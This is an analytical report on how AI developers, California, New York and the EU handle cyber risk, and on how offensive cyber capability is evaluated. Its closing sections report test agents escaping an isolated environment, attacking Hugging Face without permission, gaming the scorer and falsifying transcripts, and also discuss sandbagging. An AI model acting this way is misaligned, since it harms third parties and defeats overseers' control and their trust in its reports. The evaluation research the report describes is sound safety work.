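*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But these laws leave developers less choice on cyber risk than a voluntary policy does.

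The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people and making large attacks more powerful. For each risk, developers must define measurable capability tiers and decide in advance how much risk they would accept. If the risk is unacceptable, they must respond, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. Developers write the tiers themselves, so the Code has no common cyber threshold.

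California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats cyber risk differently. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also limits which kinds of incident count. Giving a person expert-level help is enough for CBRN weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

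So a skilled criminal who uses a model for parts of an attack and directs the rest might fall outside California's definition, however much damage the attack does. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's network is much closer to what the law describes. OpenAI's High threshold, by contrast, covers a model that greatly increases what human attackers can do, and so does the EU's definition of cyber offence. (California does cover models that evade their developer's control, whether or not they attack anyone else.)

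California's SB 53 does not set capability thresholds either. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act originally set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but after amendments in 2026 its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026.

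These rules have led both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep two sets of documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the EU's list of four risks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, which lists cyber offence and sets out tiers for assessing its models' capabilities. Anthropic therefore formally assesses cyber capability for regulators, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it. The table compares the documents.

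| Document | Lists cyber? | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Yes | High and Critical | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Tiers; the top two match High and Critical | Shows regulators how OpenAI manages the risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No | None | None set in advance; Anthropic may still restrict or pause |
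| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Yes | Tiers of capability | California can fine Anthropic for not following it |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Yes | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | An accepted safety case before wide release |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Yes | Significant help towards one of three outcomes, or uniquely enabling one | No release until the risk falls; at the higher level, development stops |
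| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Yes | Four levels, from low to critical | A pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes | Developers define their own tiers | Restriction or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable |
| California, SB 53 (in force January 2026) | Yes, for attacks without human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A published framework, incident reports and fines |
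| New York, RAISE Act (in force January 2027) | Yes, much as in California | Close to California's | A published framework, incident reports and fines |

### The argument over a formal threshold

Anthropic's experience with biology is probably the best argument against adding a cyber threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A cyber threshold would have some of the same problems. A break-in is easier to observe than progress towards a biological weapon, but people can still disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened".

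A threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company knows what to do next. OpenAI had a Critical cyber threshold but had published no examples of safeguards for it when Astra approached that level. A company without a threshold can act quickly if it only has to decide that a model looks dangerous. Anthropic had no such threshold when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release in April 2026 and offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing.

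One company's rule may also achieve little if equally capable models are available elsewhere. The commentary on the security blog suggests that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was already freely available and as capable as the restricted Mythos 5. If so, a threshold that kept Mythos 5 off the market would mostly have inconvenienced defenders. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it argued similarly about AI in general, saying that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. But this argument applies at least as well to the restrictions Anthropic did impose, so it isn't a reason to keep them informal.

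The case for a threshold starts with why Anthropic waited to set one. In 2025, it did not know whether highly capable models would need stricter safeguards or whether defensive use would make those unnecessary. A year later it had such a model and decided not to sell it to the public. In effect, it judged that defensive use did not offset the danger unless someone controlled access. Limited access was one of the measures it had said it would consider. By then it had much of the evidence it had been waiting for, but it had already removed the cyber entry from its policy.

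Anthropic's leadership does not treat cyber as a minor problem either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, mentions cyberattacks and biological weapons together as the misuse that a developer's safeguards have to prevent. The essay gives no indication that the company's main policy has a threshold for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

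Outsiders can also hold a company to a threshold. Anthropic's restrictions rest on its own judgement, and it could relax them under commercial pressure without breaking any rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour thresholds even when a particular case seems harmless, because they will find excuses as they rush towards a release. But in the same commentary, Mowshowitz doubts that they do, and expects a company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed one if the danger is obvious.

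If that is right, a cyber threshold would have changed few of Anthropic's decisions in 2026, when the danger was fairly obvious. It would be useful later, in a closer case where the company had a strong reason to release a model. The argument for a threshold seems stronger than the argument against one. Anthropic could write one with the flexibility it already allows itself in biology, where it asks for a convincing argument that the risk is low rather than a fixed list of safeguards.

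### What the difference changes in practice

The missing threshold has made little difference to which models the public can use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company limited Mythos 5 to invited users and released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which has the same weights but blocks more requests. After problems in cyber testing that summer, Anthropic set new rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, cyber tests must run in a sealed environment without internet access.

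Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, linked the delay of its next model to safeguards against unauthorised hacking. No cyber threshold required either step. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when none of its commitments apply.

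The difference is greater for models that Anthropic uses only in-house. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which under its framework also restricts development. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to offer the model to outsiders. Anthropic continued to use it, however. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level general AI first if it did not also pause internally.

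Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. A jump in hacking ability alone would not trigger that requirement. It might do so indirectly, because a model that hacks well is also better at sabotage, but Anthropic would have to make that connection itself. Hacking ability alone also would not trigger the company's promises to delay development, which apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold and depend on what competitors are doing.

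A threshold also brings outside scrutiny and published targets. Anthropic must state the risk that remains after safeguards for each of its listed threats, so anyone can question, for example, why it rated misalignment "low" in August. Its Risk Reports contain no such rating for cyber. A report needs outside review only if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for a review.

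Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a published target. The company set a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It built an automated system, compared the results with several months of bounties, and declared the target met in October 2026. The target covered only the classifiers (separate models that detect and block misuse) for chemical and biological weapons, and the bounties in the comparison concerned biology.

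## What does a mature evaluation of cyber capability consist of?

OpenAI doesn't define the "mature evaluations" that it says it has for its tracked categories. Judging by its framework and by how other organisations test models, a mature evaluation has most of the following:

- a stated threat model
- tasks that correspond to steps in that threat model
- indicative thresholds, set before the test
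- elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do
- checks by experts
- testers from outside the company

OpenAI also wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is high if most of the models the tests flag have actually crossed the capability threshold. Recall is high if the tests flag most of the models that have crossed it. Nobody can calculate either figure properly, because that would require a set of models whose true capabilities were already known.

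### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" because it can run them on every model, however often it releases one. Speed became more important once the company could improve a model's reasoning without a major new training run. Each test measures a proxy, an ability that is easy to test and tends to accompany the dangerous one. OpenAI's framework doesn't give the indicative thresholds for these tests.

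Deep dives are slower checks on these proxies, and can include almost anything that provides better evidence, such as laboratory work in biology. A model that solves nine in ten of the security puzzles in an automated test may be a good hacker, or may only be good at puzzles. Experts can find out by giving it a goal on real software and seeing how far it gets.

This arrangement corrects false alarms better than missed dangers. If an automated score is high, a deep dive may show that it exaggerated the danger. But if every score stays below its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group has less reason to ask for a deep dive and may recommend nothing further. So the automated tests need good recall above all, which requires indicative thresholds low enough to produce some false alarms. OpenAI's framework doesn't explain how cautiously OpenAI sets them.

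Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated once the best models pass nearly all of it. It then flags every strong model, so it can't show which of two is more dangerous or whether either has moved from High to Critical. Evaluators must then rely more on the slower work. Several cyber tests were saturated by late 2026.

### Elicitation

A score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. Most cyber tests run the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it issue commands, see the results and try again. A better scaffold can raise the score, as can a higher limit on tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI adjusts its testing effort to what attackers will be able to do. For example, if it plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further), because anyone who downloads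 the weights could do the same.

Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models' capabilities by much.

Refusals can also hide ability. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of biological risk, OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model. One had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections the public would get. Testers who have both kinds of version can measure what the model can do and, separately, how much of that ordinary users can reach.

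### Capture-the-flag tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks are the most common way to test a model's hacking skill. The model has to retrieve a hidden string, which it can normally reach only by finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. A program checks the answer, so the test is easy to repeat and gives comparable results for different models. A pass shows that the model has a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. But the tester has guaranteed that a solution exists, and the system is small and usually undefended.

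The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report. The newer results are for much harder tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, averaged 71.4% on AISI's most difficult set in April 2026, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

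AISI converts results like these into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It describes the method in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

1. AISI gives each task a length, the time an expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.
2. It runs the models on all the tasks and works out how often each one succeeds at different lengths.
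3. It estimates the length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the best models over time, which gives a doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI got a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from data that METR, a research non-profit, collected on general software tasks.

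Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell how much better. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a tester needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and all six once AISI removed the token limit.

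That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The doubling times are therefore good evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but they don't show how long an attack the best models could carry out, especially against a network with defenders.

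### Benchmarks on real software

A benchmark built on real vulnerabilities is less artificial than a set of puzzles. One example is ExploitBench, which American and British government testers used in July 2026 to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability. This tests the step to which OpenAI's first framework attributed most of the harm, but not whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself.

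GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a newer version of the benchmark, labelled June–August 2026, Astra scored 39% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer tasks may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the older flaws during training. Either way, a perfect score on the old version was a poor guide to performance on the new one.

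Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber. Each test gives the model a specific goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Irregular doesn't plant a vulnerability or work out an attack route in advance, so the model may have to find a zero-day. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber and on two less realistic sets of tests.

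| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attacks | Short tasks in a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: vulnerabilities | Short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Short tasks in avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes | 27% | 59% |
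| FrontierCyber: Easy | A goal on real software or hardware | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | The same | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | The same | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | The same | 0% | 0% |

Astra did only slightly better than Sol on the short tasks on networks and vulnerabilities, but it solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, against 34 for Sol. The short tasks alone would therefore understate the difference between the two models. The evasion score hardly changed, which suggests that hacking ability doesn't improve evenly.

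FrontierCyber's difficulty ratings are Irregular's predictions, but Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. People's expectations of difficulty are evidently only a rough guide to what is difficult for models. Failures are also harder to interpret than on a capture-the-flag task. Since nobody planted a flaw, a model may fail because it lacks the skill or because the target has no weakness it could have used. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but hadn't successfully attacked fully hardened targets.

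### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network where a tester can safely watch a model attempt a whole attack. The model has to decide what to do next, keep track of what it has found and recover when something fails, often over many hours. Passing shows that the model can combine its skills, which separate tasks can't show.

AISI's first two ranges were small company networks without defences, and the model started with some access. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and was the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. A developer can therefore change a model's measured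 ability considerably without changing its name, so a tester may need to repeat the tests before release.

AISI has also used its tests to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model AISI had tested. On individual tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but on the ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

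AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026 after AI agents acted against real people during an evaluation, and resumed most of its testing in the autumn, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 1 December it published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberate way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The tests on The Last Ones could show only that a model could find a route AISI had built, whereas AISI didn't know beforehand whether Zero Energy had a route at all.

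*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, and the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on individual machines. AISI gave the models a connection to the network but no login details, told them to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and left them to work out how.

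*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

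Zorz explains that the conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. No security staff or AI system was watching the network and responding to attacks. One of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip an intended stage of the attack. Other conditions may have made the task harder than a real attack. The network had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. Human guidance or a larger budget might also have improved the results.

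Twelve successes in twelve runs would not be very surprising even if the model's true success rate were only about 80%. Its performance on other networks is more uncertain, because all the runs took place on one. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most organisations use. The result is strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-protected network when nobody responds, but weak evidence about networks with people defending them.

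### Expert-led assessment and uplift studies

Automated tests need answers specified in advance, but OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) in hardened systems, and nobody has a list of those to test against. In an expert-led assessment, security researchers choose real targets, give the model good tools and judge what it produces. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts working with the model found it could discover zero-days in a browser and in the core of an operating system and build working exploits for them.

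A working exploit is hard to dispute, but a failure to produce one is weaker evidence, since different experts or more time might have changed the outcome. The method also gives no score that others can reproduce, and the experts' own skill may account for part of a success. If the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can do without help, the experts need to record carefully what they contributed.

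An uplift study measures how much more people achieve with a model than without it. The UK government commissioned one from the research organisation RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly split 157 people into two halves, one with AI tools and one without. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, but were not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three multi-step attacks in a controlled setting.

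On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The benefit to novices was largest on the first few questions, which suggests the model mainly helped them get started. But most of these differences, including those in speed, were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI.

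This is weak evidence that AI helps little. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same challenge, the margin of error on the difference between the halves could have been as much as 16 points, and it would be wider for novices alone. An attack that nobody completes also can't reveal a modest benefit. Half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused, so the study partly measured the models' safeguards.

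Aguirre and colleagues also tested models that are now dated, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time they published in May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack alone. When a model can do most of the work itself, the user's skill matters less, so a study of people receiving advice may miss most of the danger. The RAND study also didn't include skilled attackers who automate their work, the main focus of OpenAI's High threshold.

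### Reports of actual misuse

Reports of real attacks are the most realistic evidence because they describe actual victims, defenders and attackers' motives. They can show that a predicted kind of misuse happens, but are much less useful for estimating what a new model could do, since they arrive late and cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

An accurate report on cyber attacks can soon be out of date. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September.

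The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. An investigator can establish that an attacker used AI without knowing whether the attack would have happened anyway. These incidents therefore provide little evidence about the most advanced models, but they support the threat model in which AI multiplies ordinary attacks.

### Where would AI make an attack cheaper?

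Google DeepMind used records of misuse to decide what to test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They argued that the main danger is that AI will make the most labour-intensive parts of an attack much easier. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept many attackers from trying. This research framework is separate from DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the company's thresholds.

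Their method has four stages:

1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepted communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks. They looked for attacks that were frequent, damaging and likely to benefit from AI.
2. Find the bottlenecks. The researchers divided an attack into seven steps, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. They used detailed records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate what each step costs.
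3. Test models on the bottlenecks. Useful measures include how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much its user needs to know, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the cost of attacks.

The bottlenecks matter because the most a model can save an attacker on any step is that step's share of the attack's total cost. Eliminating the cost of a step that accounts for 10% of the total saves 10%, while halving the cost of a step that accounts for 60% saves 30%. An impressive score on a test of the first step could therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

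Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished tasks from Pattern Labs. The model solved 11: both of the simplest, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also concluded that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected steps where AI already showed promise, such as staying hidden in a network.

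Those scores come from a model much weaker than current ones, which could issue only 30 commands per task. Gemini did far better at evasion than at exploitation, whereas in Irregular's tests a year and a half later, GPT-6 Astra solved every short exploitation task but only about half of the evasion tasks. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough. But if exploitation has become easy, evasion may now be a bottleneck, and a range like Zero Energy, where no defenders respond, would tend not to reveal it.

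The framework is weakest at its last stage. The researchers published success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, but they did not measure any reduction in the cost of an attack. Doing so would require a reliable estimate of what every step costs a human attacker, and assumptions about how attackers would spend what they saved. The basket of attacks consists of ones that people already carry out, so it would be a poor guide to the novel strategies in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

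DeepMind's approach may suit the High threshold better, though. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to larger cyber operations. Most cyber tests measure skills without establishing whether those skills were the bottleneck, while DeepMind's approach at least offers a way to find out. Combining the two approaches seems sensible, using an analysis of attack costs to decide what the automated tests should cover and deep dives to check the results.

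### Biology and self-improvement

In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), each of the three tracked categories has tests tied to a threshold and a separate group of "additional informational assessments". The categories differ more in how directly their tests measure the dangerous ability than in this structure.

OpenAI tests models with expert-written questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, including how to solve laboratory problems. It also tests whether a model can use tools such as online ordering. A correct answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could use it successfully. Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, where a model can carry out a whole attack without hurting anyone.

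That makes even careful outside checks harder to interpret. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It found mixed changes on its biology benchmarks, with no clear jump in ability. The same model's cyber result, 12 successful break-ins out of 12, is much easier to interpret.

Self-improvement is even harder to evaluate. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. That month Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A program can check whether a model's code runs, but it can't easily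 check whether the model chose a worthwhile experiment or would notice that a project was failing.

Anthropic didn't rely on that judgement alone. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. When a test is too immature to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can reasonably do some of the work that crossing it would require.

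OpenAI still assigns levels. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). But its definition of High uses researchers' work in 2024 as the baseline. Nobody can rerun that year with the model, so the ratings depend on indirect tests and judgement.

A computer can confirm that a model broke into a network, but OpenAI's threat model for High is about upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders everywhere. Whether a model does this depends on how many people get access to it, what they do with it and how quickly others repair their systems. A test of the model can't measure any of these.

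## How far can the results of cyber evaluations be trusted?

The same cyber test can both understate and overstate a model's ability. The benchmark ExploitGym has most of the errors that can cause this. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), researchers from four universities and institutes published it in May 2026. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in popular software. In each task, a model must turn a reported flaw into a working exploit and prove that it works by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI was running ExploitGym in July 2026 when its models left the test environment and broke into another company's systems.

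### Errors that hide ability

Weak elicitation and small budgets both lower a score. In the results published in May, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, which implies that at least one model had solved each of the other 700. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI counted many attempts by several models, some of them newer, and some of the answers may have come from cheating. But the gap gives an idea of how much one model's published result can understate what AI models can do.

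Attackers can also retry. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% success rate becomes a 64% chance over 20 attempts. The gain is smaller against a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert someone. A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that fails all ten of its runs on a cyber range could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

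Refusals lower a model's score, but testers can use versions of the model that seldom refuse. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to correct for because it looks like ordinary failure, so testers may have no reason to doubt the result.

A model can also fail a task for reasons other than inability or concealment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July incident, found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for other agents.

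Broken tasks are a less obvious problem. According to METR, some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw can't be exploited in the way the task requires. These tasks aren't always easy to identify. If all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%. The benchmark would then be saturated at that score, but readers could mistake the remaining 22% for room to improve.

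### Errors that exaggerate it

Hints raise a model's score. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both specify which flaw to exploit, so a high score on either is weak evidence that the model could find a flaw by itself.

Training data can also raise a model's score. Real flaws tend to have public patches and write-ups, which a model may have learned from. That may be one reason GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the newer version of ExploitBench. A fresh test set, such as the one for Astra, avoids the problem until its tasks become public.

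Undefended targets exaggerate ability because nobody notices the model's mistakes. This matters most in long attacks, where one noisy step could end the attempt.

Models can also cheat. The ExploitGym paper describes a scorer that checks both whether the model found the flag and whether it used the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version checked only the flag. METR found that agents worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, without solving the task, within hours of making contact with one another. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, and someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models could exploit almost anything.

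Saturation causes a different error, by hiding differences between models, as Irregular's short tasks did for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### What it means to call a result a lower bound

OpenAI reasonably treats its capability results as lower bounds. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded on another attempt, or with different tools or a larger budget.

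Because tests can underestimate a model's abilities, developers use elicitation and expert-led tests to bring out as much ability as they can. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company gave some agents far more reasoning tokens for ExploitGym than its public products allow. A developer can also set its indicative thresholds below the level of ability that worries it, to leave a margin for what the tests missed.

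A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine, so someone has to check how the model got its answers. That is a lot of work. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The other limit is that no test provides an upper bound on a model's capability, which a developer needs in order to say the model is below a threshold. The developer has to judge how much margin to allow. OpenAI in effect admitted this limit in August 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

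### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might underperform to seem harmless, behave unusually well, or look for ways to satisfy the scorer. The ExploitGym agents looked for ways to satisfy the scorer. After getting online, some read the benchmark's paper and public code, and many reasoned at length about how OpenAI would mark their work, which OpenAI calls "metagaming".

Most agents already had the correct flag but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it. Many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had an answer that would have passed.

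Agents also did extensive research into altering their records because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the observed attempts changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a developer has to keep records that the model under test can't access.

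The agents' bad behaviour in this test doesn't fit the reassuring explanation that they believed nothing in it was real. Some recognised that Hugging Face was an outside company and that they had no permission to attack it. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and took part anyway, while a few others refused to join.

When a model recognises a test, measurements of how it chooses to behave suffer more than measurements of what it can do. The model can behave well because it knows about the test, but that knowledge alone doesn't let it break into a network. Behaviour also depends heavily on the setting, so a propensity measured in one setting may be a poor guide to another. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions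 and software of a public product.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Both ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, because OpenAI wanted to see the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way out through an internal service that supplied software packages.

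The trouble had started during training in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the run.

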